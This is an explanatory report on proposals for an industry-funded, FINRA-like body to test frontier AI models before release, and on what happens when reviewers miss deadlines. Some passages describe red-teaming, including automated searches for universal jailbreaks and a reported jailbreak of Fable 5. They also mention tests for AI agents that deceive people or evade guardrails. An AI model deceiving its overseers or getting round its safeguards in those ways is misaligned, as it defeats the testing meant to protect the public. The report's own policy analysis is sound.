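# Self-regulatory organisations and review deadlines for testing AI models before release

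## What is a self-regulatory organisation, and why is one proposed for AI testing?

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for the industry that pays for it, under a government agency's supervision. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves. In 2026 several AI companies, US officials and scholars proposed testing the most capable AI models before release, and some of them want a body modelled on FINRA to do the testing. Some proposals also set a deadline for the review, and at least one lets the developer release the model if the reviewer misses it.

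### The four features of an SRO

FINRA has the features that usually mark an SRO. A US brokerage firm must join FINRA to stay in business, because it has no other body to register with. The industry pays fees that fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's markets regulator. FINRA's rules bind its members, and it can fine a firm or bar it for good. The SEC supervises FINRA by approving its rules and hearing appeals from its decisions, and can overrule it. This account comes from *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), an early proposal to copy the design for AI.

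Congress has also used the design for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Kahn (2026) claims in *A FINRA for AI?* that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to SROs and oversee them. That is hard to reconcile with Thomas's list, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises the grid body. Congress could therefore put an SRO for AI under an agency other than the SEC.

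A voluntary industry body cannot compel companies as a self-regulatory organisation can. The Frontier Model Forum is an association through which the major AI developers, except Elon Musk's xAI as of April 2026, coordinate how they manage risk. No statute backs it, no company has to join and no agency oversees it. A company's voluntary promises are weaker still, because the company can withdraw them. Thomas cites Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

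A standards body, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department, writes technical standards and leaves it to others to require them. The term causes some confusion in the AI debate because Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind when he made his proposal, uses "Standards Body" for what is in substance an SRO. He bases it on FINRA and would eventually have it decide which AI models may enter the US market, a power NIST does not have.

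A government licensing agency decides directly whether a product may be sold, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for drugs. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, points out in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that procedure also limits the agency, because a statute lists the grounds for refusal, the FDA must explain a refusal in writing, and the company can appeal, ultimately to a court. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for such an agency for AI, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. To a developer waiting for a decision, a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) that can block a release may feel much the same. The two differ in who writes the rules, who pays the testers and whether civil-service limits apply to the testers' salaries.

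### Frontier models, testing and deadlines

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, but a rule needs a more precise definition. Thomas would start with training compute and cover any developer whose model took 10^26 or more floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train. Only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold. Because compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, he wants the supervisor to replace it later with a test of capability. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, would use test scores from the start, on benchmarks that the new body would choose and keep up to date. Anthropic has suggested triggers based on a firm's finances.

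Pre-deployment testing measures what a model can do and how hard it is to get past the safeguards that keep users from misusing it. To find out what a model can do, testers give it dangerous tasks. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes tests on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, in which Sol found bugs and the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a working attack by itself. Hassabis also includes biological threats among the things to test for, along with signs that an AI agent is deceiving people or trying to get around its guardrails.

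For the second, testers attack the model themselves, which is called red-teaming. They look for jailbreaks, which are ways of making a model do what its safeguards forbid. Some jailbreaks are narrow and unlock a particular answer in particular circumstances, while universal jailbreaks unlock a whole range of forbidden capabilities. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Safeguards can matter more to a release decision than capabilities do. Anthropic offered the public Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with heavy safeguards, but kept Mythos 5 itself for a restricted group. In government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit within NIST, tests frontier models.

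A review deadline is the maximum time a reviewer has to decide or finish its tests. A minimum testing period, which Thomas mentions among the rules that an AI SRO might adopt, is the shortest time a review can last. The two are easy to confuse. Hassabis wrote that developers would share a model "up to 30 days before release", which would give the reviewer a month at most. Kahn, summarising him a week later, wrote that they would submit it at least 30 days before release, which would make the developer wait at least a month.

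The lapse rule determines what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. Suppose a developer submits a model on 1 March, the reviewer has 30 days, and on 31 March its staff are halfway through the biology tests. Under deemed approval, the model counts as having passed and has the same standing as one that went through every test. Under permission to proceed, the developer may release the model even though it has not been approved. A lapse rule can also favour the reviewer by treating the missed deadline as a refusal, or it can let the wait continue.

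### How the idea arose in 2026

Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, published his first proposal on 29 April. He argues that a developer that takes longer to test a model will release it later, lose customers to faster rivals and may then lose the investors who pay for its next model. Each company therefore has a reason to cut its tests, even if all of them would prefer that none did so, and Thomas says that OpenAI had already shortened its own. The companies cannot just agree to slow down, because such an agreement might break antitrust law. A statute requiring every developer to join a self-regulatory organisation would put them all under the same rule and make the coordination lawful.

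Thomas also prefers an SRO to an ordinary agency because the companies hold the knowledge a tester needs, government salaries do not attract the people who have it, and the technology changes faster than Congress legislates. In his July article he concedes that Congress could give an agency industry funding, high salaries and quick rulemaking, but he argues that in practice it has given that combination only to SROs. That argument would no longer hold if Congress gave an AI agency all three.

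The federal government first tried a lighter, voluntary approach. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to help decide which ones to cover. Under one clause, nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing. The order contains no lapse rule, and on paper it hardly needs one, because a developer can release its model without approval even if the reviewer doesn't respond.

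Ten days later, on 12 June, the government intervened by other means. The Commerce Department notified Anthropic that Fable 5, released that week, and Mythos 5 now fell under the Export Administration Regulations, according to Dasgupta's *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (2026). Anthropic had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Because it could not check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone. The Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), described the order as the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models.

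The reason for the order is still partly unclear. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that other public models could find the same minor bugs without a jailbreak. Anthropic is an interested party, but Ball, who had no stake in the model, found it unclear how severe the jailbreak was and how precisely officials had described their concern to the company. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some trusted US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

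Also on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers at the government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at around 20 organisations. This was a staged release, in which a developer first gives a model to a limited group and widens access as testing continues. Developers had chosen to stage releases before, but The Next Web (2026) described this as the first American launch of a frontier model with a government-managed access list. Accounts differ on how much control the government had. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved access customer by customer, while OpenAI spoke of sharing names and receiving feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public in the week before 14 July, after negotiations and testing with the Commerce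 Department.

In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation, and Google's proposed a body modelled on FINRA, called "FARO". In his personal essay of 14 July, Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body under federal oversight. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, but would later have to pass the body's tests. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he called the June crackdown "a bit of a wake-up call" and said he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

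Later that week Bloomberg reported, in a story Claims Journal ran as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The June order had already given the Treasury a share in designing the voluntary framework, and Bessent had brought together the heads of the AI companies and the largest banks. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan and that the president had not yet seen it. They did not say which tests the regulator would run, who would fund it or what the SEC would do.

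By then the idea had wide support among technology executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk, who both called Hassabis's proposal thoughtful. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now directs research at the nonprofit LawZero, objected that it needed a clear route from voluntary to mandatory testing. Two months later there was still no such route. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026) reported in mid-September that the administration had set up a voluntary review process in early August without disclosing how it worked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on their own regulator, but they would need a law, partly to protect them from antitrust charges. Trump and several of his allies had just repeated that they did not want to constrain the industry.

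### The two complaints behind a deadline

Developers complain that they cannot predict when the government will step in or on what grounds. Critics cited by Roytburg and Nolan describe an improvised licensing regime with no published criteria and no appeal. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Altman said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

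A deadline would address only part of this complaint. Anthropic's models were under export controls for 18 days, and GPT-5.6 spent roughly two weeks in its limited preview, both less than the 30 days contemplated for a review in the June order. The length of the wait hurt the companies less than not knowing when it would end or what would end it. A fixed limit would at least have given OpenAI a date. It would not have helped Anthropic, which had worked with government testers in the weeks before the launch and received its order after the model was on sale. Anthropic lacked a rule about how far a completed review protects a developer afterwards.

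The other complaint, about waiting in a queue at an understaffed reviewer, is harder to document. Neither Anthropic's statement of 12 June nor OpenAI's of 26 June mentions a backlog. There is clearer evidence of the worry in the bargaining over the June order. A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, some industry officials pushed for 14, and the signed order set the limit at 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Bessent gave senators a different account on 3 June, saying that the only change from the earlier draft was a shorter deadline for setting up a cybersecurity clearinghouse, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

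There are also reasons to doubt the reviewer's capacity. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had earlier replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, which he does not expect Congress to authorise for civil servants. He proposes industry funding to address the staff shortage. A deadline does not reduce the shortage. Together with the lapse rule, it determines whether the developer has to wait or the public gets a model that nobody has finished testing.

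## How does FINRA make and enforce its rules?

FINRA can discipline a broker because Congress authorised private regulators for the securities business in 1938 and later required brokers to join one. Nearly all of its work concerns how firms behave once they are in business. It reviews only a few things before a firm acts, and those reviews are the closest parallel in its rulebook to testing an AI model before release.

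### Why a broker has to join

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left the stock exchanges to police their own members under the new SEC's supervision. Dealers who traded directly with one another, or "over the counter", had no equivalent body to police them. The *Maloney Act* (1938) provided for one by adding section 15A to the Exchange Act. That section lets an association of brokers and dealers register with the SEC and discipline its members with the backing of federal law. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939. No other association registered under section 15A until 2001, when a futures-industry body did so for limited purposes, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*.

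Joining was voluntary at first, but members could deal with one another at wholesale prices while outsiders paid retail, an advantage that the SEC Historical Society describes as "government-sanctioned cartelization". Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. Under the U.S. Code's section on the *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*, a firm's SEC registration now takes effect only once it joins a registered association, and trading without membership is unlawful. A firm that trades only on an exchange can join that exchange instead, and the SEC can grant exemptions.

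The members of such an association compete with each other and could use it to keep newcomers out, so Section 15A, as codified in the U.S. Code, sets conditions. The association must admit any registered broker-dealer unless it has a recognised ground for refusal, such as a record of serious misconduct. It must give its members fair representation in choosing directors, and at least one director must represent investors and the companies that issue securities. It must allocate its fees equitably and follow a fair procedure when it punishes a member or turns an applicant away. Its rules may not fix commissions, or burden competition more than the Act's purposes require.

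FINRA was formed in 2007. Until then, the New York Stock Exchange regulated its own member firms, many of which also belonged to NASD and so answered to two private regulators. On 26 July, the SEC (2007) approved NASD's merger with the exchange's member-regulation arm, and the combined body began work as FINRA four days later.

### Members, money and the board

FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered individuals, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). It had about 3,700 employees at the end of 2025, about 500 fewer than a year earlier, after a voluntary buyout and a reorganisation. Most member firms are small. In April 2026 FINRA (2026) counted 2,847 firms with no more than 150 registered people and 156 with 500 or more.

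FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating expenses of $1,224 million, about 10 per cent below the 2025 budget. The $1.3 billion in Thomas's account is consistent with what FINRA spent in 2024 and 2025. FINRA expects revenue of $1,623 million, including $1,089 million from regulatory fees, which depend mainly on a firm's income, its trading volume and the number of its representatives. Charges for particular services, such as registering staff, setting exams and reviewing advertisements, bring in another $420 million. Exchanges and other regulators pay most of the rest for work that FINRA does on their behalf. Fee income has recently exceeded costs by so much that FINRA returned $150 million to its members for 2024 and 2025.

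Fines are a small part of FINRA's income. It imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. Its annual report gives $77.6 million because it also counts disgorgement, the profits that wrongdoers had to hand over. FINRA sets its operating budget as if it would collect no fines, does not tie pay to them, and may spend them only on listed purposes such as new systems, training and investor education. Its staff therefore have little financial reason to fine a firm more heavily than the case deserves.

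The board has 22 seats. FINRA reserves 10 for the industry, 11 for public governors and one for its chief executive. Thomas counts 12 public governors, one more than FINRA lists, although the by-laws allow the board to grow to 25. A public governor may not have a material business relationship with a broker-dealer or an SRO, but may have had a career in the industry. Current public governors include a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley and two former directors of the SEC's trading and markets division. The chair, Scott Curtis, is an industry governor and the chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial, a large member firm.

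Member firms elect only seven of the governors. Small firms choose three, mid-size firms one and large firms three, so the 156 large firms have as many elected seats as the 2,847 small ones. The board appoints another fourteen, including every public governor, from candidates its own nominating committee proposes.

### How a rule gets from a draft to the SEC

A FINRA rule usually starts with the staff, who draft it and consult member firms through standing advisory committees. One of these committees advises the staff on how a proposed measure would affect small firms, according to FINRA's *Special Notice* (2026). FINRA may also publish a draft for public comment. The board then votes. It approved three proposals in December 2025 (FINRA, 2025) and five more at its first meeting of 2026. The five proposals included a shorter wait before a candidate can retake a qualification exam, according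 to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Board of Governors Approves Five Rule Proposals Under Rule Modernization Initiative* (2026).

After the board approves a proposal, FINRA has to file it with the SEC, which publishes it in the Federal Register, collects comments and decides whether to approve it, within time limits set by the Exchange Act. With limited exceptions, a FINRA rule takes effect only if the SEC approves it. FINRA must file fee changes too. In 2024 the board approved a plan to raise fees, and FINRA filed it with the SEC later that year, with most of the increase due to take effect from 2026 (FINRA, 2024).

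The filing that created FINRA illustrates how long each stage can take. NASD announced the merger on 28 November 2006. On 19 March 2007 it asked the SEC to approve the by-law changes that the merger required, and the SEC published the request a week later. The SEC received 80 letters from 72 commenters (SEC, 2007). NASD answered them on 29 May and sent a further response on 16 July. The SEC approved the changes on 26 July, a little over four months after the filing and about eight months after the announcement. This filing probably drew more argument than most, because few filings rearrange the regulation of a whole industry, but even routine rules have to pass through the same steps.

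Congress originally wanted the SEC to be less closely involved. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" while the exchanges led. According to a commentary by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress made more of the private bodies' rules and penalties subject to SEC approval or review. It also gave the SEC more power to change those rules itself. Thomas notes that the SEC rarely uses this power. It seldom needs to, because an SRO that expects the SEC to refuse a rule will usually change the draft first.

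### A disciplinary case from the first visit to a federal court

Suppose FINRA examiners visit a small brokerage and find that it has been selling risky notes to retired customers without asking whether they could afford to lose the money. The visit may have been routine. In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 examinations scheduled according to risk, enough to reach fewer than a third of its members. It also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by a specific cause, such as a complaint. If a problem is minor, the matter ends when the firm corrects it. Selling unsuitable notes to retired customers is more serious, so the examiners pass the case to the enforcement staff.

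The enforcement staff now invite the firm and its lawyers to an introductory meeting, as Mint reported from a conference in Washington. The firm can volunteer information and describe what it has already put right, which may reduce the penalty. Near the end of the fact-finding, the staff meet the firm again to share their findings and hear its response. In June 2025 FINRA also began a pilot for firms that report their own serious failures. About 30 cases have gone through it, and Julie Glynn, a senior enforcement official, says that they ended sooner and without formal action. This is FINRA's assessment of its own programme, based on a small number of cases in which the firms had chosen to come forward.

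If the staff decide to recommend charges, they normally tell the firm and let it argue against the charges in writing. Most cases then settle. To settle, the firm signs a letter of acceptance, waiver and consent. In it, the firm consents to a penalty and to FINRA's findings, usually without admitting or denying them, and gives up its right to a hearing and an appeal.

A firm that refuses to settle goes before a hearing panel, usually made up of a hearing officer and two people from the industry. FINRA employs the hearing officer but keeps the role separate from its enforcement staff. The panel consults published guidelines on penalties and can fine the firm, suspend it, expel it or order it to repay its customers. The firm can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA body with members from inside and outside the industry, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court of appeals.

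Whether a penalty applies during those appeals can matter more to a firm than the final ruling. Under FINRA's rules, an appeal to the SEC suspends most penalties but not an expulsion, so a firm could be out of business before any public official had reviewed its case. One federal appeals court has found, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably cannot use its fast-track procedure to expel a member before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. A developer whose model had failed a review would face the same problem, because a model that is state of the art in March may have little commercial value by the time the developer wins an appeal.

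FINRA rarely expels firms. In 2025 it expelled one and suspended four, while it barred 187 individuals from the industry and suspended 235. It ordered firms and brokers to pay $17.1 million to harmed customers, and it referred 1,729 matters to the SEC, other regulators or the police and prosecutors. Counts of its disciplinary cases differ. FINRA's *Key Statistics* gives 730 new disciplinary actions for 2024, whereas the law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 552 for that year and 431 for 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). Cases may fall because firms behave better or because the regulator looks less hard, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which.

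### What FINRA reviews in advance

FINRA's most thorough advance review is of new firms, which may not trade until it admits them. An applicant sends FINRA its business plan, finances, written procedures for supervising staff and details of the people who will run it. FINRA interviews the applicant and checks whether the firm has enough capital, whether its people are qualified and have clean records, and whether its supervision suits the business it wants to do. It can refuse the firm or admit it only for certain lines of business.

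Because a plan shows only what a firm intends to do, the U.S. Code requires the SEC or the firm's private regulator to inspect a new broker-dealer within six months of its registration. The SEC can delay this inspection by up to six more months for whole classes of firms. A member also needs FINRA's approval before it makes a material change to its business, such as underwriting share offerings for the first time. Most people who sell securities must first pass an exam. FINRA administered more than 322,000 exams in 2025, some of them for other regulators.

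Rule 5110 covers public offerings. When a company sells shares to the public, it hires brokerage firms as underwriters to find buyers, and the underwriters could charge too much. They must therefore send FINRA the offering documents and an account of everything they will receive, including fees, expenses and any shares or warrants in the company. FINRA checks whether these terms are unfair or unreasonable, and the underwriters may not sell the securities until it has said it has no objection. Some offerings are exempt, including many by large companies with a long record of public reporting.

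This process has much the same form as a pre-release review of an AI model, since someone files documents, a private body examines them, and no sale takes place until it has answered. But FINRA does not assess whether the shares are worth buying. A company with no customers and no viable product can receive a no-objection opinion if its underwriters' pay is reasonable.

Rule 2210 governs advertising, and FINRA usually does not review advertisements before firms use them. A qualified supervisor at the firm approves most advertisements aimed at the public, and the firm files certain kinds with FINRA only after it starts using them. A firm in its first year of membership, however, must file advertisements for public media at least ten business days before using them. All firms must give the same notice for a few sensitive types, such as advertisements for security futures, which are contracts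 to buy or sell a share at a later date. They must also make any changes FINRA requires before using these advertisements. FINRA requires communications to be "fair, balanced and not misleading". Its reviewers check the text for exaggerated claims and missing risks, but do not test the product.

### What would carry over to testing models

FINRA examines the people who sell securities, what they charge and what they tell customers. It never certifies that a product is safe. It can work mostly after the event because an examiner can still read the orders and messages behind a bad sale a year later, and the firm can often give the customer the money back. An AI reviewer would have to judge the product itself before release, because no later payment could undo the harm from a model that helps someone carry out a biological attack.

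Much of FINRA's system would still be useful. Congress could make membership a condition of releasing a frontier model, as it did for trading in securities, and could require the new body to file its rules with a supervisor. The body could inspect developers' records and interview their staff. Thomas proposes that its examiners follow a model from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and that developers be able to appeal to the body's board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court. He also suggests licensing the safety officers who sign off on a developer's tests. Like brokers, these officers would then personally risk losing their licences.

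A self-regulatory organisation for AI could also set its own pay, as FINRA does, but it would have to spend more. FINRA spent $1,138 million on pay and benefits in 2025, including the one-off cost of its buyout. That is roughly $300,000 per employee, less than a third of Thomas's estimate for a good AI engineer.

Some parts of FINRA's design depend on having thousands of members. FINRA can usually find industry panellists for a hearing who do not compete directly with the accused firm, and it can group firms by size for elections. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so an industry panellist hearing a case against one of them would probably work for a rival.

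A self-regulatory body for AI would have to invent its tests. FINRA's examiners check a firm's conduct against rules that specify its obligations, whereas nobody has yet agreed how much help with a cyberattack a model may give before it fails. The dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak was partly about where to set that limit. Any pass mark would also need frequent revision. If every revision required a filing like NASD's, which was approved four months after the request, the standard could be out of date by the time it took effect. The statute would have to let the body change its technical tests quickly, within limits the supervisor had already approved.

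The new body would also need the power to hold back a particular model. Rule 5110 shows how such a power could be written into law, but FINRA's main sanctions fall on firms and individuals, and suspending a whole company because one of its models failed a test would be far too broad a penalty. Thomas says AI enforcement would "primarily" involve examination, but he also wants every model to pass safety evaluations before anyone deploys it, even inside the company that built it. FINRA has long experience of examinations but no counterpart to these safety evaluations, which are the part of the process where a review deadline would matter most.

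Another gap is models made by developers who are not members. FINRA can regulate only its members and the people who work for them, but anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published. Thomas would have the supervisor keep a register of open-weight models that have passed its tests, and would make companies that deploy open-weight models in the United States responsible for using only registered ones. He would not let foreign developers join, partly because their staff could not get the security clearances that some of the tests require.

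The Cato Institute commentary opposes giving one body all these powers. It proposes several private evaluators, each supervised by the agency that already knows its field. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would supervise one for cyber risks, and the Department of Health and Human Services would supervise one for biological risks. The evaluators would set standards and run tests, while a federal agency would make or promptly review any decision to keep a model off the market. Specialised evaluators might well be better at testing in their own fields, and a model built for a single purpose might need only one of them. But a frontier model is general-purpose and would have to satisfy them all, so its release would wait for whichever evaluator finished last.

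## What can happen when a reviewer misses a deadline?

US law contains at least five lapse rules, which determine what happens when a reviewer misses a deadline. Under deemed approval, the application counts as approved. Permission to proceed lets the applicant go ahead without an approval. Under deemed refusal, the application counts as rejected. Escalation lets the applicant ask a higher body to order a decision. If the deadline is only a target date, the application stays pending.

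### Deemed approval: exchange rules and mobile-phone masts

Section 19(b)(2) of the Exchange Act limits how long the SEC may take to review a rule filed by FINRA or a stock exchange. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, the SEC has 45 days after the proposal appears in the Federal Register to approve the rule, disapprove it or open proceedings on whether to disapprove it. It can take up to 45 more days if it publishes its reasons or the SRO agrees.

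If the SEC opens proceedings, it must tell the SRO which grounds for disapproval it is considering and offer it a hearing. It must then issue an order within 180 days of publication, a limit it can extend to at most 240 days. The rule is deemed approved if the SEC misses the deadline for opening proceedings or for issuing the final order. The SEC also may not approve a rule in the first 30 days after publication unless it finds and publishes a good reason.

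In 2025 a proposal from Cboe, an options exchange, went through every stage of review. Cboe wanted to list options on shares in trusts that hold a commodity, such as gold or bitcoin. The dates come from an SEC notice in the Federal Register (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Days since publication | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | | Cboe files the proposal |
| 19 March | 0 | The proposal appears in the Federal Register |
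| 25 April | 37 | The SEC extends the 45-day period |
| 12 June | 85 | The SEC opens proceedings |
| 4 September | 169 | The SEC extends the 180-day limit |
| 14 November | 240 | The final deadline passes and the rule is deemed approved |

Cboe's was one of 16 proposals that gained deemed approval between 20 October and 15 November. Five came from the New York Stock Exchange and its sister exchanges, and concerned services for customers who keep computers in the exchanges' data centres. Those five were deemed approved on day 45 because the SEC had neither decided on them nor extended the review period. The SEC gave no reason in its notice, but the federal government was shut down from 1 October to 12 November, and all 16 deadlines fell during the shutdown or within three days of its end. If a shutdown closed the supervisor of an industry-funded AI regulator, the regulator could stay open,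 and under the same lapse rule its new testing standards could take effect without review.

When the SEC misses a deadline, approval covers only the text that it has published. BOX, another options exchange, sent the SEC an amended version of a similar proposal on 5 November. The deadline passed six days later, and the version published in May gained approval. BOX explains in the Federal Register (2025) that it filed again on 14 November to add the amended text to its rulebook. That text contained additional conditions, including a minimum market value of $700 million for the crypto asset behind the shares. An AI developer could have the same difficulty if it strengthened a model's safeguards during a review and the deadline then passed.

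BOX's second filing took effect immediately, under another part of section 19 that lets some rule changes start on filing and gives the SEC 60 days to suspend them. In support, BOX cited a nearly identical proposal from Nasdaq ISE, a competitor, which had been deemed approved in October after the SEC missed its deadline.

Only some of the deadlines in section 19 lead to deemed approval when the SEC misses them. When a new body applies to register as an SRO, the SEC has 90 days to register it or open proceedings, and must finish those proceedings within 180 days of publication, or up to 270 with an extension for good cause. The statute does not provide for deemed approval when these limits pass, so a body that has heard nothing after 270 days is still not an SRO.

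A simpler version of deemed approval applies to mobile-phone masts. *Wireless Facility Modifications* (2021), a rule of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gives a local government 60 days to act on a request to add, remove or replace equipment on an existing mast. If it neither approves nor denies the request in that time, the request is "deemed granted". The grant takes effect only when the applicant tells the local government in writing that the period has run out, so officials learn of it before the work becomes lawful. A federal appeals court upheld this use of deemed approval in 2015, as Thompson reported in *FCC Wireless Infrastructure Deployment Rules Affirmed By 4th Circuit* (2015).

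The mast rule covers only changes that leave the structure much as it was. Outside public rights-of-way, for example, an applicant may raise a tower by 10 per cent, or by the height of one more set of antennas if that is greater. The local government must approve any request that fits the definition, so the public loses little if it misses the deadline. For other wireless sites, a local authority that misses the deadline is only presumed under the Code of Federal Regulations to have taken unreasonably long, which helps an applicant in court but does not let it build. The FCC (2025) is reconsidering these rules and may extend deemed approval to such sites. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Agenda Targets November to Finalize Wireless Siting Rules* reports that the final decision is scheduled for 2 November. Local governments have objected.

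### Escalation: firms that apply to FINRA

FINRA does not give firms the deemed approval that it gets itself when the SEC is late. Its membership department is supposed to decide within 30 days of interviewing the applicant or receiving the last additional documents, whichever is later. Under FINRA's *1014. Department Decision*, a firm that has no decision 180 days after applying can write to FINRA's board. The board then has seven days to tell the department either to decide immediately or to show good cause for taking longer. If the department shows good cause, the board can extend the time limit by up to 90 days.

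A firm that applied on 1 March could therefore complain to the board after 28 August and might have to wait until 26 November. The rule contains no further remedy if the department misses that date too, and the firm never becomes a member automatically because FINRA was slow.

Some kinds of past misconduct create a presumption that the department should refuse an applicant. Deemed approval could let a firm with such a record handle customers' money just because the department had a backlog. Escalation to the board puts pressure on the staff without that risk. But if the department is late because it has too few reviewers, an order from the board will mostly move one applicant ahead of the others.

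### Permission to proceed: clinical trials and mergers

A company that wants to try an unapproved drug on people must first send the FDA an investigational new drug application (IND), with a description of the planned trial. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the IND goes into effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the FDA has ordered a clinical hold. The company may then begin the trial even if the FDA has not responded. The FDA can also let the trial start sooner.

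The FDA can stop a trial without showing that it is dangerous. According to the FDA's *Clinical Hold Decision*, its drug centre orders a hold when it "does not believe, or cannot confirm" that the trial is free of unreasonable risk to patients. A reviewer who reaches day 29 with serious unanswered questions can therefore use them as grounds for a hold. The FDA can give the order by telephone and send the written reasons up to 30 days later. When commenters asked for a right to appeal before some holds took effect, the FDA replied in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that its procedures had to suit reviewers who had little time to decide.

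If the FDA does not respond by its deadline, a trial can start, with two exceptions. Trials in which patients cannot give informed consent, such as some emergency research, need the FDA's written authorisation, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. And if the FDA has ordered a hold, the trial may start only once the FDA tells the company that it may.

Large mergers follow a similar pattern under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act. The companies notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days. If neither agency has asked for more information by then, the companies may complete the deal, but the agencies can still challenge it afterwards.

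### Deemed refusal and target dates

Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, a person who wants compensation for a federal employee's negligence must first submit a claim to the employee's agency. If the agency has not resolved the claim within six months, the claimant may treat the delay as a final denial or keep waiting. This rule mainly helps the claimant, who cannot sue until the claim is denied.

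Deemed refusal would keep an untested AI model off the market. But it would help the developer less than it helps an injured claimant, because a court case, like an appeal against a failed review, could come too late. The reviewer could also refuse a model without explanation by doing nothing, unless the statute required it to give reasons.

The FDA has a target date for replying to companies whose trials it has put on hold. It is supposed to reply within 30 days after a company has answered every point in the hold letter. *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), a manual for FDA staff, calls this a "goal date". Staff who miss it must tell the company, discuss how far the review has got and record the reason for the delay. The trial stays on hold, because a missed target date gives the company no right to begin. The date may still influence the reviewers, since their managers can see who misses it.

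### Approval, permission and a finding of safety

These lapse rules have different legal effects, but none of them makes the product safer. Approval is a decision that an application meets a legal standard. To approve a stock exchange's rule, the SEC must find that the rule is consistent with the Exchange Act, and it requires the exchange to demonstrate this. Deemed approval gives the rule the same legal status without that finding.

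Permission to proceed only removes a legal bar. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company whose IND is in effect may ship its drug for use in trials without the approval normally required before marketing, but it may not put the drug on general sale. The FDA may still be writing its reviews when the trial starts. Under the FDA manual, specialists who do not recommend a hold have until day 60 to complete their reviews, and a trial can have been running for a month by then.

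Even a regulator that explicitly approves a product may not have concluded, from evidence, that the product itself is safe. In November 2025 the SEC approved the listing of a fund that held several crypto assets, over an objection that hacking and extreme price swings would endanger investors. In its order in the Federal Register, the SEC acknowledged the concerns but said it had to approve a rule that met the Act's requirements. In its view, the Act does not require a product to be immune from manipulation.

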